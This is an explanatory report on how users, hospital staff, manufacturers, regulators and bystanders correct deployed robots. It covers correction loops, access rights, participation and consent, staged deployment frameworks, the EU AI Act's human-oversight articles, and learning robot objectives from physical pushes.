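# How stakeholders correct deployed robots: roles, timing and feedback mechanisms

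## What correcting a deployed robot involves

A deployed robot is a physical machine that acts with some autonomy where people use it, such as a self-driving car, a delivery robot on a pavement, or a cart that drives itself through a hospital with clean linen. Its policy is the programmed or learned function that turns sensor readings into action. The manufacturer builds the robot or its software and can change that policy. The deployer, such as a hospital, a warehouse or a transport operator, puts the robot to use. Bystanders are the many people who encounter the robot but had no say in its being there. Everyone who uses, runs, makes, regulates or is affected by the robot is a stakeholder in how it behaves.

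Correcting a deployed robot means changing what it does once it is in service. The change can be as brief as a nurse pausing the robot for a minute or as permanent as a hospital returning it to the manufacturer. Most corrections fall between these and need several people, because the person who notices a fault can rarely access the software that causes it.

### Why some faults appear only in use

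Manufacturers test robots in simulation and on trial sites before they sell them. Many kinds of failure still go undetected until deployment, according to *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), because open and changing surroundings produce rare cases that controlled tests miss. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise trace some weaknesses in service to tests that left out rare events and changing conditions. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026), who have 42 years of combined experience deploying robots in public, give a more ordinary example in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, where a motor overheated because the site was more crowded than in any of the team's tests.

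Faults in a deployed robot can also take weeks to appear and days to fix. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes the people who set up, watch over and troubleshoot robots. One of them ran two small humanoid robots at the front desk of a university building for about a month. A rare fault appeared only after a few weeks. The conversation froze, but the robot kept moving its arms until somebody reset it. Once this happened while nobody was supervising, and the team returned hours later to find its joints overheating. They reset the robot and put it back to work, since a failure meant only discarding some data. Finding and patching the bug took several more days of reading sensor logs.

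Some faults occur while a robot is working as designed. In *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021) studied robots that pulled heavy carts through the basement of a Danish hospital, where staff left boxes and containers in the narrow hallways. The robots' safety system stopped them when they came close to a person or an object, and they often stood in the way. Staff had expected the robots to fit in with their pace and did not realise that the stops were meant to prevent injuries. Eight of the 16 kitchen workers in the study did the robots' work themselves because they felt they could not rely on them.

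The hospital had run no pilot, and Tornbjerg and Kanstrup think one might have exposed these problems in time for adjustments. A pilot in another hospital would have been less informative. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) warns that results depend on layout, handover procedures and the choice of tasks, so they do not transfer without a comparable workflow. Short trials also rarely expose the reliability gaps and maintenance burdens that emerge in long deployments, so *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends logging missed dockings, network drops and recovery times from the outset.

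### The correction loop

The correction loop runs from a problem to a confirmed remedy in six stages: noticing, reporting, diagnosing, deciding, changing and verifying. An invented case, loosely modelled on the Danish basement, shows who acts at each stage.

A hospital uses a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. At about half past seven each morning, catering staff park breakfast trolleys along one wall of a ward corridor. The robot arrives, detects that the gap is too narrow, stops in the middle of the corridor and waits. A porter pushing a patient's bed cannot get past.

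The porter notices the fault and can either pause the robot and push it aside or call a nurse who knows how. This clears the corridor, but the robot will come back by the same route the next morning.

To prevent the same blockage the next morning, the porter or nurse has to report it to someone with access to the robot's configuration, and say when and where it happened and what stood in the corridor. In the Danish case, frustrated workers switched robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. This got the robots out of the way, but nobody could learn from it what was wrong with the route. When a robot did not arrive, the kitchen staff could not be sure whether a technical error or a colleague had stopped it.

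The hospital's engineer diagnoses the problem from the report and the robot's logs. The cause might be a dirty sensor, a badly drawn map, an over-cautious safety margin, a perception model that misjudges the width of gaps, or the trolleys themselves. Each needs a different fix. The symptom may also appear in a later processing step than the one at fault, because, as Yang and colleagues stress, an early error can distort every step that follows. If the engineer cannot explain the fault, the manufacturer's specialists have to investigate, which can be slow. Porfirio and colleagues describe a hat shop in Japan where a remote expert gave the shop's safety staff a temporary workaround while searching the logs for the cause.

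Suppose the engineer finds that the robot did what its manufacturer intended, and the gap was smaller than its safety margin. Someone then has to decide who should compromise. Moving the trolleys would make work for catering, a later delivery would make the ward wait for its medicines, and a smaller margin would raise the risk of a collision and require the manufacturer's agreement. The facilities manager therefore agrees with the ward and catering to close the corridor to the robot between seven and eight and send it round by a service lift.

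The engineer edits the map. Somebody then has to watch the corridor for a week or two to check that the change has worked and that the robot has not begun to block the lift instead. The Danish hospital and the robots' developers had tried marking robot lanes on the floor at hallway junctions so that people would know where to expect the robots. A check soon after the lanes were painted would have shown that the robots were not keeping to them, because they had to steer round people, trucks and whatever lay on the floor.

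### The levels at which behaviour can change

The hospital in the example changed a map. It had other options, which differ in how long their effects last and who can use them.

| Level | What it could mean for the blocked corridor | Who normally has access |
|---|---|---|
| One-off instruction | Pause the robot or send it elsewhere | Trained staff beside it; sometimes the manufacturer's technicians at a distance |
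| Setting | Shorten the wait before it looks for another route | The deployer's engineer |
| Map or operating limit (the places, times, speeds and conditions in which it may act) | Close the corridor to it from seven to eight | The deployer's operators and engineers, or the firm that installed it |
| Explicit rule | Make it pull in to the wall whenever something blocks its path | Usually the manufacturer; the deployer where staff can program task sequences |
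| Retrained policy | Improve its judgement of which gaps it can pass | The manufacturer |
| Hardware | Add a sensor or fit a narrower base | The manufacturer; the deployer for routine parts |
| Permission to operate | Take it off the ward or out of the hospital | The deployer indoors; usually a public authority as well on roads and pavements |

Manuals from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), which made the robots in the Danish basement, give a concrete example of the last column. MiR's *Train users* classes people who are only near the robot as indirect users, who need to know only how to behave around it. Direct users assign tasks, pause the robot and press the emergency stop. Operators also create and change tasks and map features. Commissioners set up the system, draw the maps, assess the risks and restrict what everyone else can access in the interface. The porter in the example would be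 an indirect user, with no recognised role in changing anything.

Who can correct a robot depends partly on login rights. MiR's *Robot interface Reference Guide* (2021) lists three default access levels, for the distributor, the customer's production engineer and the daily operator, and permissions attach to user groups. A hospital could probably let a ward manager close a corridor to robots without new software from the manufacturer. This may not be wise, though, because map changes can create new hazards. MiR's *Commissioning* requires a new risk assessment for any major change made during setup.

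At the lowest level, help may be remote. Vanderbilt University Medical Center says its staff choose a robot's destination on a touch screen, while technicians at the manufacturer, Aethon, monitor the robots around the clock from Pittsburgh. If a robot runs into trouble, a technician can look through its camera to assess the situation.

Map changes are better suited to preventing nuisances than dangers. MiR's software lets users mark forbidden zones, but MiR's *General safety precautions* warns against relying on them for safety, because a robot that has lost track of its position or has a blocked wheel can drive into one. A staircase therefore needs bollards to keep robots out. Explicit rules can cover situations that a map cannot. HFM Magazine's *Robots assist Stanford Hospital’s environmental services team* describes delivery robots that pull over to the side of the hallway when a fire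 alarm sounds and stop when anyone touches them.

Retraining is a deeper correction that changes the learned part of the policy. It sometimes uses human-in-the-loop training, in which people's corrections, demonstrations or preferences update what the robot has learned. Porfirio and colleagues imagine a hospital robot that cannot understand a nurse's spoken instructions. A bioengineer could quickly restrict it to a few keywords, but chooses to retrain its speech recognition, which takes weeks of testing and validation. Meanwhile, the nurses complain to the administration, which moves the medication round to a quieter time, upsetting nurses who were used to the old one. The vignette is fictional, though one of its authors works in a hospital system. Unlike the table, it shows that two people can act on the same complaint at different levels without waiting for each other.

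Withdrawing the robot is the bluntest remedy, and some deployers use it. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* follows Moxi, a delivery robot that arrived at Good Samaritan Hospital near Seattle in the summer of 2023. Nurses said that it got lost in corridors and hesitated in front of lifts; at a sister hospital it wedged a nurse into the corner of a lift. The manufacturer, Diligent Robotics, kept engineers on site for an extended period to make changes quickly. Good Samaritan still dropped the robot in July 2024, and the sister hospital did the same in August 2025. Diligent's chief executive says the early work with the hospital group helped the company refine how Moxi uses lifts, so later customers probably got at least some of the benefit.

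### Who may affect the robot, and when

In *Socially Cognizant Robotics for a Technology Enhanced Society*, Dana, Andrews and colleagues (2023) ask who can engage with a robot system and affect it, and in what organisational role. They also ask when those people have the power to do so, given society's goals and constraints. In the corridor, the porter can affect the robot at half past seven but has no say over its route. The engineer controls the route but learns of the problem only if somebody reports it.

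The Rutgers University team, which includes engineers, psychologists and planning scholars, separates synchronous from asynchronous engagement. Synchronous feedback reaches the robot while it acts and can change what it does in that moment. Asynchronous feedback comes after the event and changes later behaviour through people and institutions. One person can give both about the same incident, as the porter does by pausing the robot and then filing a report. (Dana and colleagues draw the asynchronous category more widely, and include the labelled data and recorded demonstrations that go into a robot's training before anyone meets it in a corridor.)

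At the level of society, their synchronous channel is real-time training in which robots and people adapt to one another. Their asynchronous channels are discussions with stakeholders, surveys, ethnographic observation, ethical evaluation, the market's uptake of new products, organisations' guidelines and policies, legal proceedings, and government regulation, incentives and information. They argue that these channels make it easier for social, economic and political forces to affect robot design. This resembles what other writers call society-in-the-loop, where public goals help to steer the machine.

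Of the items on that list, surveys and ethnographic studies collect information but oblige nobody to act on it, whereas courts and regulators can compel a change. Dana and colleagues expect markets to give quick feedback, because buyers adopt innovations gradually and by choice, and political systems to react more slowly, through liability suits and often lengthy policymaking. But market feedback comes from whoever pays, which for a hospital robot is the hospital. A porter's experience affects the market only if managers hear of it, or if use falls so low that they notice, as eventually happened with Moxi.

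The proposal rests on the conjecture that "all robot systems will have unintended consequences", which people may fully discover and measure only after the first deployment. No set of cases could prove a claim about all robots, and the Danish study suggests that a decent pilot can reveal some of these consequences earlier. But if even a fair share of robots have such consequences, designers should expect to revise their robots, and Dana and colleagues want mechanisms in place to collect feedback, fix problems and redeploy. In one of their ten questions for designers, they also ask for a list of possible unintended consequences in advance.

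Three of the other questions directly concern correction. What is the schedule for iteration, given the tension between careful design and fast development? Can users give feedback, and is there a plan to act on it? What specific mechanisms let a person bypass or improve the robot's automated decisions while it works? The second question mentions only users, so it leaves out bystanders like the porter, even though designers should consult bystanders before deployment.

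All this is a proposal for design practice, and Dana and colleagues report no test of any of the channels. They also leave the questions of who corrects a robot and when largely open, since they don't assign powers to particular roles or set time limits. Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023) partly answers the question of who in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*, based on fieldwork with mobile robots at three Danish hospitals. The study concluded that staff need a clear division of responsibility for the robots among themselves, and dedicated people to support them.

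## Who can change a robot's behaviour and what roles they should hold

Tornbjerg Eriksen recommends that hospitals divide responsibility clearly. Such a division is hard to draw up when "having a say" can mean anything from a porter's complaint to a regulator's order, so it helps to distinguish six powers that the phrase covers.

To *report* is to tell someone able to act that the robot has done something wrong. To *advise* is to offer information or a recommendation that the recipient may reject. To *instruct* is to give the robot a command that it carries out under its existing rules. To *stop* the robot is to halt it on the spot or take it out of service. To *set rules* is to change what governs its later behaviour, such as its map, software, operating limits or permit. To *verify* is to check whether a change has worked, with enough standing that someone must reopen the matter if it has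 not.

### Where the powers usually lie

The table describes common practice, which is often not what anyone would design. Contracts, products and local law can alter almost any cell.

| Stakeholder | Report | Advise | Instruct | Stop | Set rules | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | If asked | Within the tasks on offer | Usually | Personal preferences | Informally |
| Front-line worker | Yes | If asked | If trained and logged in | Yes | Rarely | Sees the result, seldom has standing |
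| Remote assistant | Yes | Yes, to the robot | No | Depends on the system | No | No |
| Deployer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maps, settings, place of use | On its own site |
| Manufacturer | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, at a distance | Sometimes, at a distance | Software and hardware | In its own tests and logs |
| Bystander | If a channel exists | Rarely | No | In practice, often | No | No |
| Emergency responder | Yes | Yes | At the scene, if the robot can take the order | At the scene | No | No |
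| City | Yes | Yes | No | If it controls the permit | If the law leaves it room | Against its own conditions |
| Regulator | Yes | Yes | No | By order to a company | Yes | Yes |
| Investigator | Yes, in public | Yes | No | Rarely | No | Can ask what became of its advice |
| Court | No | No | No | By order, once someone sues | Between the parties | Relies on others' evidence |

Of the powers people hold over a deployed robot, the bystander's power to stop it is probably the oddest. Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had deployed social robots in Dubai's service sector for *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars*. One had run a delivery robot at Expo 2020, where visitors constantly kept it from finishing its deliveries. The team had the robot announce that it was on its way to a customer, but people stopped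 it anyway. When it tried to sidestep them, they kept playing with it. It worked best for the robot to stand still until the visitor got bored. The same robot later spent a year and a half delivering in a residential district, where people interfered with it much less.

If a robot halts to avoid hitting people, anyone can stop it by standing in its way. This is a weak form of authority, since it lasts only as long as the person stands there. It also gives the robot little information, because its sensors may register both a child playing and a resident who objects to robots on the pavement simply as obstacles.

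A remote assistant may see through the camera exactly what the robot should do, but can only advise it, because the robot keeps control of its own movement. Other designs, such as the robot avatars also covered in the Dubai interviews, give the remote person more power. These avatars act autonomously some of the time, but a human operator can instruct them, take over the body and speak through it.

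Investigators often learn more about a failure than anyone else, but they have almost no power to force changes. One reason for this limit is that companies and witnesses may talk more freely to a body that cannot punish them. Courts can order changes, but only after somebody has brought a case, and they mostly deal with harm that has already happened.

The rows marked "yes" under reporting don't show whether people would trust the channel. Aymerich-Franch and colleagues asked their interviewees whether a robot avatar should collect feedback and handle complaints. All thought the task important, but they rated the robot's suitability either very high or very low, and one feared that customers "might feel that they are not being taken seriously". People will make few complaints through a channel they distrust, and the deployer may mistake the low number for satisfaction.

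In the last column, the people who see the result tend to have the least say. The porter in the blocked hospital corridor would know within a morning whether the robot was still in the way, but the engineer closes the case. The manufacturer's logs would show where the robot went, but probably not that it held up a patient's bed.

### Competing claims to authority

People give at least four reasons why someone should have the power to change a robot's behaviour, whether or not they have it now: the person is affected by the robot, knows the setting, is able to make the change, or would be liable if someone got hurt.

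Suppose the hospital rejects the detour by the service lift and asks for a smaller safety margin, so the medicine robot can get past the breakfast trolleys. Patients and porters are the most affected, because a heavy machine would pass closer to them. Catering staff know the setting best, including how far the trolleys stick out on a busy morning. Only the manufacturer can safely change the margin. Liability for a crushed hand could fall on the hospital, the manufacturer or both, depending on the contract and the law. Each of these groups has a different reason to have a say, and they are unlikely to agree. For example, the catering staff may want the robot to get past, while the manufacturer's lawyers would rather it waited.

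No single criterion can determine who should hold each of the six powers. Being affected by a robot is a very good reason to be able to report problems and stop it, because people can tell that a machine is about to hit them without understanding braking distances. It is a weaker reason to be able to choose the margin. Knowing the setting helps people advise and verify, but that knowledge is also partial. Catering staff, for example, know the trolleys but not the robot's sensors.

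The ability to change a robot's software seems to create a duty more than a right. If only the manufacturer can edit the software, it should have to respond to requests for changes. But its technical skill does not qualify it to decide how much risk a patient should bear to get medicines promptly. In practice, the manufacturer often decides by default, because nothing changes until it acts.

Whoever is liable for a robot's mistakes has the strongest case for making the final decision, because whoever pays for a mistake has reason to avoid it. But a decision-maker who thinks only of liability will focus on harms that lead to claims, such as injuries. Ten minutes' delay every morning almost never leads to a claim, so they will tend to choose a robot that stops too often. The kitchen workers in Denmark who gave up on their robots had to put up with that kind of caution.

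Ownership is a further complication. Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) held workshops on robots that coach people in wellbeing for *Who Owns the Robot?*. The 22 participants were six visitors to a science festival, 12 attendees of a conference for women in computer science, and four researchers interested in the history and philosophy of science. Participants asked who had been consulted in the design, who owned the robot and who could see the data. Members of the last group said they would not use such a robot if their employer had access to what it recorded. They also worried that an employer wanting to score well on staff wellbeing might require them to use the robot, and so to pretend to be well.

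An employer who provides a coaching robot controls its use and may well be liable for it, so two of the four grounds favour letting the employer decide. But the people affected gave the employer's control as their reason for staying away, and they seemed to trust a healthcare provider more. The sample is small, and the participants had seen only a brief demonstration or a video, so this is evidence of what people worry about in advance. It still supports Axelsson and colleagues' modest conclusion that people who do not want such a robot should be able to refuse it without losing access to other help.

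### Reporting, deciding and verifying under one roof

If the hospital hears about the blocked corridor, changes the map and checks the result itself, it can finish in a fortnight. Its staff know the building, and bringing in an outside inspector to settle a dispute over breakfast trolleys would add delay and cost. For small faults, this is reason enough to leave all three tasks with the deployer.

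Each task gives an organisation a chance to go easy on itself. Every report means either work or an admission of fault, so the people who must act on reports have some reason to prefer fewer of them. People who check their own remedy have some reason to stop looking once it appears to work. This can happen even when people act in good faith: an engineer who rerouted the robot past the lift will naturally check the corridor, and may not think to check near the lift.

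How far to separate the tasks should depend on how bad the worst outcome is and who would suffer it. If the worst outcome is a nuisance that staff can undo in minutes, it is probably enough for one person in the building to decide on the fix and for the porter to verify that it worked. If the robot could injure someone, or if the harm would fall on outsiders such as pedestrians, someone outside the building should do at least one of the tasks.

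Reporting is the easiest role to move outside the deployer and the manufacturer. A second address for complaints costs little and does not delay repairs. Decision-making is harder to move because the manufacturer has to take part in any change to its software. Independent checking of the remedy is between the two in difficulty, since the checker needs the robot's logs and current software version, which the manufacturer usually holds. Without a right to those records, an outside checker would have to rely on the manufacturer's account.

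### Consultation without influence, and the problem of vetoes

Deployers and manufacturers often respond to such worries by inviting people to take part in design. The standard criticism is that people can take part without influencing the result, and it dates back to Sherry Arnstein, an American who had worked on federal urban programmes. "A Ladder of Citizen Participation", which she published in 1969, ranks ways of involving the public by how much power they give the public. The bottom two of its eight rungs are manipulation and therapy, which Arnstein did not count as participation. Next come informing, consultation and placation, which she classed as tokenism. Only the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people actual influence over the result.

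Someone who may only report and advise never gets beyond the ladder's tokenism rungs. The power to stop a robot fits the ladder less well, because visitors at the Expo could halt a delivery but had no influence over why the robot was there.

Mona Sloane and colleagues applied the criticism to machine learning in "Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" (2020). They warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a system look legitimate but keeps the decisions to itself. They also pointed out that much participation is unrecognised work. For example, ward staff who spend a summer reporting a robot's faults are testing the product for its manufacturer.

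Even specialists find it difficult to distinguish useful participation from token participation. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), by Fernando Delgado and colleagues, combines an analysis of recent research with interviews with 12 AI researchers and practitioners. It finds that most people in the field agree that people affected by AI should take part in its design, but their approaches vary enormously, and it remains hard to assess how much agency each approach gives participants.

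Studies of robots have the same weakness. Aymerich-Franch and colleagues studied how design could keep bystanders from obstructing robots, and interviewed people in industry and government who had deployed them. They did not ask any bystanders why they had obstructed a robot. Axelsson and colleagues did consult communities that robot developers seldom hear from, but the result was four questions for developers to reflect on, which developers can ignore.

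Participation can also be unbalanced in rule-making. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, who said that all but one of the 11 or 12 participants in a European Commission consultation on AI policy came from industry. His organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying, but a count of attendees is hard to slant.

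If nothing happens when the people consulted object, they were only giving advice and had no influence. But this does not mean every objection should prevail. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) explains why through the idea of informed consent, the rule that researchers may not experiment on people who have not agreed. For a new technology in public use, it may be impossible to identify everyone who might be affected. Even if it were possible, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. The information a sensible person would want before agreeing may also not exist yet.

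Two engineering ethicists, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, proposed that a group with similar interests and exposure could consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel replies that they leave unclear whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, each member again has a veto. If a majority is enough, the outvoted members have not consented, although the vote may still be a fair way of respecting people's autonomy.

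He also distinguishes risks that individuals bear separately from risks that people bear together. The person who talks to a robot wellbeing coach bears most of the risk, so an individual right to refuse works well. A delivery robot on a pavement is different because residents can't opt out individually, and one resident's refusal would decide the matter for the whole street.

Stakeholders can have powers stronger than advice but weaker than a veto. A deployer could have to answer objections in writing, with reasons. Ward staff or residents could have a voting seat on the body that sets the operating limits, or the power to force a review once enough of them complain. They could also be allowed to suspend a robot for a week during an investigation. Arrangements like these let people without a veto change the outcome, and they address the criticism better than another workshop would.

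### Deployment as a staged experiment

Van de Poel's argument about consent is part of a larger proposal about experimental technologies, which he defines as those that people have too little experience of operating to judge their benefits and risks. This definition excludes a bridge of a familiar design. He lists swarm robots and automated vehicles among the technologies whose effects on society are hard to foresee. Putting such a technology into use is in effect an experiment on society, even if nobody planned it as one.

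David Collingridge described a dilemma: a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its social effects, but by the time those effects are plain, it is too entrenched to change easily. Most approaches try to predict the effects better. Van de Poel recommends introducing the technology gradually, observing its effects, and using the results to improve both the technology and the way it enters society. He judges such experiments by four principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies his framework to AI at work, where people also use new tools in ways their engineers did not expect.

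Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) give the most developed version for robots in *Acceptable Misalignment*. They consider robots capable of open-ended learning, which keep acquiring skills that their designers did not specify. They argue that some of what such a robot learns will conflict with people's values, because no process of choosing values and building them in can be complete. They therefore think developers should not only aim for the closest possible match but also ask under what conditions the remaining mismatches are acceptable.

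Van Lier and colleagues compare the risk from a robot to the risk in a playground. Children will fall, so playground builders limit the height of the drop and soften the ground. The risk that remains after such precautions is called *residual risk* in risk management. Van Lier and colleagues hold that a robot's residual risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions.

The risk must be *limited*, meaning that there are credible bounds on the harm. Relevant factors include the harm's likelihood and severity, the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether small harms could add up. A frequent fault may be tolerable if it is easy to repair, but a catastrophic risk is not acceptable just because it is unlikely. The risk must also be *justified*. Workers may put up with a robot because they lack information or have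 no alternative, so their acquiescence is weak evidence that the risk is justified. The justification must also consider who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. Finally, the judgement must be *modifiable*, because circumstances change. For example, hotter summers have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children, a danger its builders had no reason to consider.

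Authority then passes through four stages.

Developers are responsible for *system alignment*. They make the robot robust, test it and disclose what they do not know about it. They also match its appearance to its abilities, since people expect eyes to see and a humanoid to move like a human. Boston Dynamics' Atlas can stand up in ways no person could, so someone nearby may misjudge where its limbs will go. If developers cannot credibly limit a risk, they should narrow the operating conditions or not deploy the robot.

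*Context alignment* brings in a group of practitioners, regulators, social scientists, ethicists and other stakeholders. The group lists what could go wrong with the robot in a particular place and role, and how likely and serious each incident would be. It can approve the robot, reject it, or make approval depend on further measures. One such measure is to rearrange the surroundings to suit the robot, as the Danish hospital tried to do with its painted lanes. Van Lier and colleagues would allow this only where the robot is the preferred option for a job worth doing, because rearrangement can mean extra labour and restrictions for workers. Otherwise the robot goes back to its developers.

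In *normative alignment*, a robot enters one organisation, such as a hospital, school or museum, and learns there under supervision. Its area of activity grows step by step. The organisation's stakeholders decide which learned behaviours to keep and which to phase out, and their decisions define the range of behaviours the robot is authorised to learn.

*Individual alignment* comes last, when private users may teach the robot at home, but only within those limits. Van Lier and colleagues compare this to pet ownership, where only some animals require a licence. A monitoring team could disable and remove a malfunctioning robot, insurance could compensate injured people, and people who misuse a robot could lose their licence.

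The order makes sense because organisations can watch a robot more closely than households can, and a mistake is easier to catch in one museum than in ten thousand kitchens. The scheme also has a group set the rules while giving individuals a limited but real power to teach the robot, which is more than most consultations offer.

The framework runs into difficulty when someone wants to change the envelope. For example, a hospital's stakeholders might forbid the robot to enter bathrooms, to protect patients' privacy. If the robot were later sold for home use, a woman who lives alone might want it to come into the bathroom when she falls, but she could not teach it to. She would not have been in the group that made the rule, and the framework does not say whom she should ask to change it.

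Van Lier and colleagues want the organisation to keep oversight and the envelope to remain open to updates. But the hospital does not know the user's home and has no obligation to the user. The manufacturer has a commercial reason to help, but for the same reason it should not decide alone, since the stages exist partly to restrain it. A regulator would have the standing to decide, but it would need a steady flow of reports from private homes. The least bad option may be to let a public body reopen the envelope, require manufacturers to pass on what home users report, and keep the original organisation as an adviser. Van Lier and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not settled who should oversee the stages or what legislation would make anyone follow them.

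The third stage of the framework is meant to find behaviours that are "acceptable to all", which would again create a veto, since one objector in the hospital could block something useful to everyone else. Elsewhere, the framework allows a behaviour that helps only some people, provided that there are credible reasons for it. Only the second position is workable, but it needs a decision rule, which the framework lacks.

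Nobody has yet run a robot through all four stages. The third stage also depends on an organisation with clear boundaries, where the relevant stakeholders can be identified, and a pavement has no equivalent. Van Lier and colleagues concede that most applied robots need nothing close to full open-ended learning. For a hospital cart that learns little after delivery, the first two stages and the three conditions are the most useful.

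### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Existing law partly settles who must oversee what. Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 concern high-risk systems, and two of the Act's articles deal with the people who supervise those systems.

The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about design. Manufacturers, whom the Act calls providers, must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to override it, decide not to use it, or stop it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The measures should be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy.

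The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and to support them. A hospital that told a porter to watch a robot but forbade the porter to pause it would not meet this requirement. A deployer with reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. It must report serious incidents immediately and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

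Together, the articles cover instructing, stopping and reporting quite well. Because reports also go to an authority, the hospital and its supplier need not be the only ones who know about a fault. The articles cover the other powers much less well. Workers have a right to be informed, which is the third rung of Arnstein's ladder, and bystanders get no power of their own. Article 14 requires two competent people to separately check a remote biometric identification before a deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses, but it has no comparable rule for confirming that somebody has corrected a robot's fault.

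These duties will apply to most robots only indirectly, if at all. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules and removed machinery from the products to which they apply directly.

| High-risk AI in | Article 14 | Article 26 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that monitor workers or allocate their tasks | Applies directly | Applies directly | 2 December 2027 |
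| Medical devices, toys and lifts | Applies directly | Applies directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, which includes most hospital carts and warehouse robots | Through new requirements in machinery law | Not on the list to carry over | By 2 August 2028 |
| Road vehicles | The Commission must take it into account in later vehicle rules | Does not apply | None fixed |

The first row concerns software, but it can also matter for robots. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists employee monitoring, performance evaluation and task allocation among the uses in question. A warehouse system that directs robots and also rates the people working beside them could therefore fall under both articles from December 2027.

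For machinery, the Commission must write new health and safety requirements that reflect the AI Act's design rules, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and providers' reporting of serious incidents. That list omits Article 26, so a nurse should get a robot with a proper stop function, but the Act will not oblige the hospital to appoint someone with the authority to use it, or to tell the porters before the robot arrives. Employers' general safety duties may fill some of the gap. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the existing safety requirements for machinery continue to apply in full until the new ones arrive.

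Some robots will fall outside the high-risk class. Under the amendments, AI that serves only convenience or service efficiency does not perform a safety function. A cart with a conventional safety scanner and a learned route planner might therefore not count as high-risk, even if it often blocks corridors.

Robots already on the market have a further exemption. If a manufacturer lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the provision was "a loophole" and gave companies an incentive to sell risky systems early.

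The exemption could also discourage correction, because it ends when the manufacturer makes a significant change to the design. A company that fixes a fault in an exempt medical robot by rebuilding its learned control system might bring the whole model under the Act, whereas a workaround on the ward would keep the exemption. The effect will depend largely on whether authorities treat a safety fix as a significant change.

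## Correction in real time by people who watch or guide the robot

The stop function that Article 14 requires is the simplest form of synchronous feedback. People who watch or guide a robot can also push its arm, take over its controls, or answer a question it sends to a control room. Each of these changes what the robot does within seconds, so the person can see the correction work, but how long the correction lasts varies widely.

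| What the person does | What happens in the robot | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the emergency stop | The brakes engage and the motors lose power | Nothing; after a reset the robot runs the same policy |
| Pushes the arm or takes the controls | The robot yields, then resumes its plan | Nothing, unless the software learns from the push |
| Answers a remote assistance request | The driving software uses the answer as one more input | Nothing, unless engineers later train on the record |
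| Gives a correction that the system stores as training data | Retraining alters the policy | A different response in similar situations |

A correction changes the robot's later behavior only if somebody stores it and trains on it. The person giving the correction often cannot tell whether that will happen, because a push feels the same whether the software records it or discards it. A warehouse worker who has moved a robot arm away from the same shelf five times may believe she is teaching it, even though the manufacturer has never seen the data. In that case, she would do better to file a report.

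### Learning from a push

Many robot arms that work near people use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. The controller measures how far the joints are from their planned positions and applies a proportional restoring force, with some damping. A person can push the arm aside fairly easily, but once they let go, it returns to its path and continues doing whatever prompted the push.

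Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that when people push a robot, they usually do so deliberately, so the push is informative. If someone presses down on an arm carrying a mug too high above a table, the push is evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. Their method uses this evidence to change the objective during the task.

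The robot scores each possible path with a reward. The reward is a weighted sum of the path's features, such as the mug's height or its distance from the person, minus a penalty for human effort. A planner picks the path with the best score. The method assumes the person knows the right weights and the robot has only an estimate of them.

A push acts at one moment, so the software first works out what whole path the person probably had in mind, by bending the planned path smoothly in the direction of the force. It then compares the features of the two paths and updates the weights:

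new weights = old weights + step size × (features of corrected path − features of original path)

The software plans again with the new weights and repeats the cycle for as long as the person keeps pushing.

Suppose a robot carries a mug from a high shelf to the far end of a table. It scores paths on two features: the mug's height above the table, summed over points along the path, and the path's length. The starting weights are 0 for height and −1 for length, so the robot ignores height and takes the shortest route, which has a height total of 20 and a length of 10. Someone then pushes the arm down, and the bent path has a height total of 8 and a length of 11, a change of −12 in height and +1 in length. With a step size of 0.05, the height weight moves to −0.6 and the length weight to −0.95.

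| | Height total | Length | Reward with old weights | Reward with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original path | 20 | 10 | −10 | −21.5 |
| Corrected path | 8 | 11 | −11 | −15.25 |

The lower path now scores better than the original under the updated weights, so the robot keeps the mug low after the person lets go.

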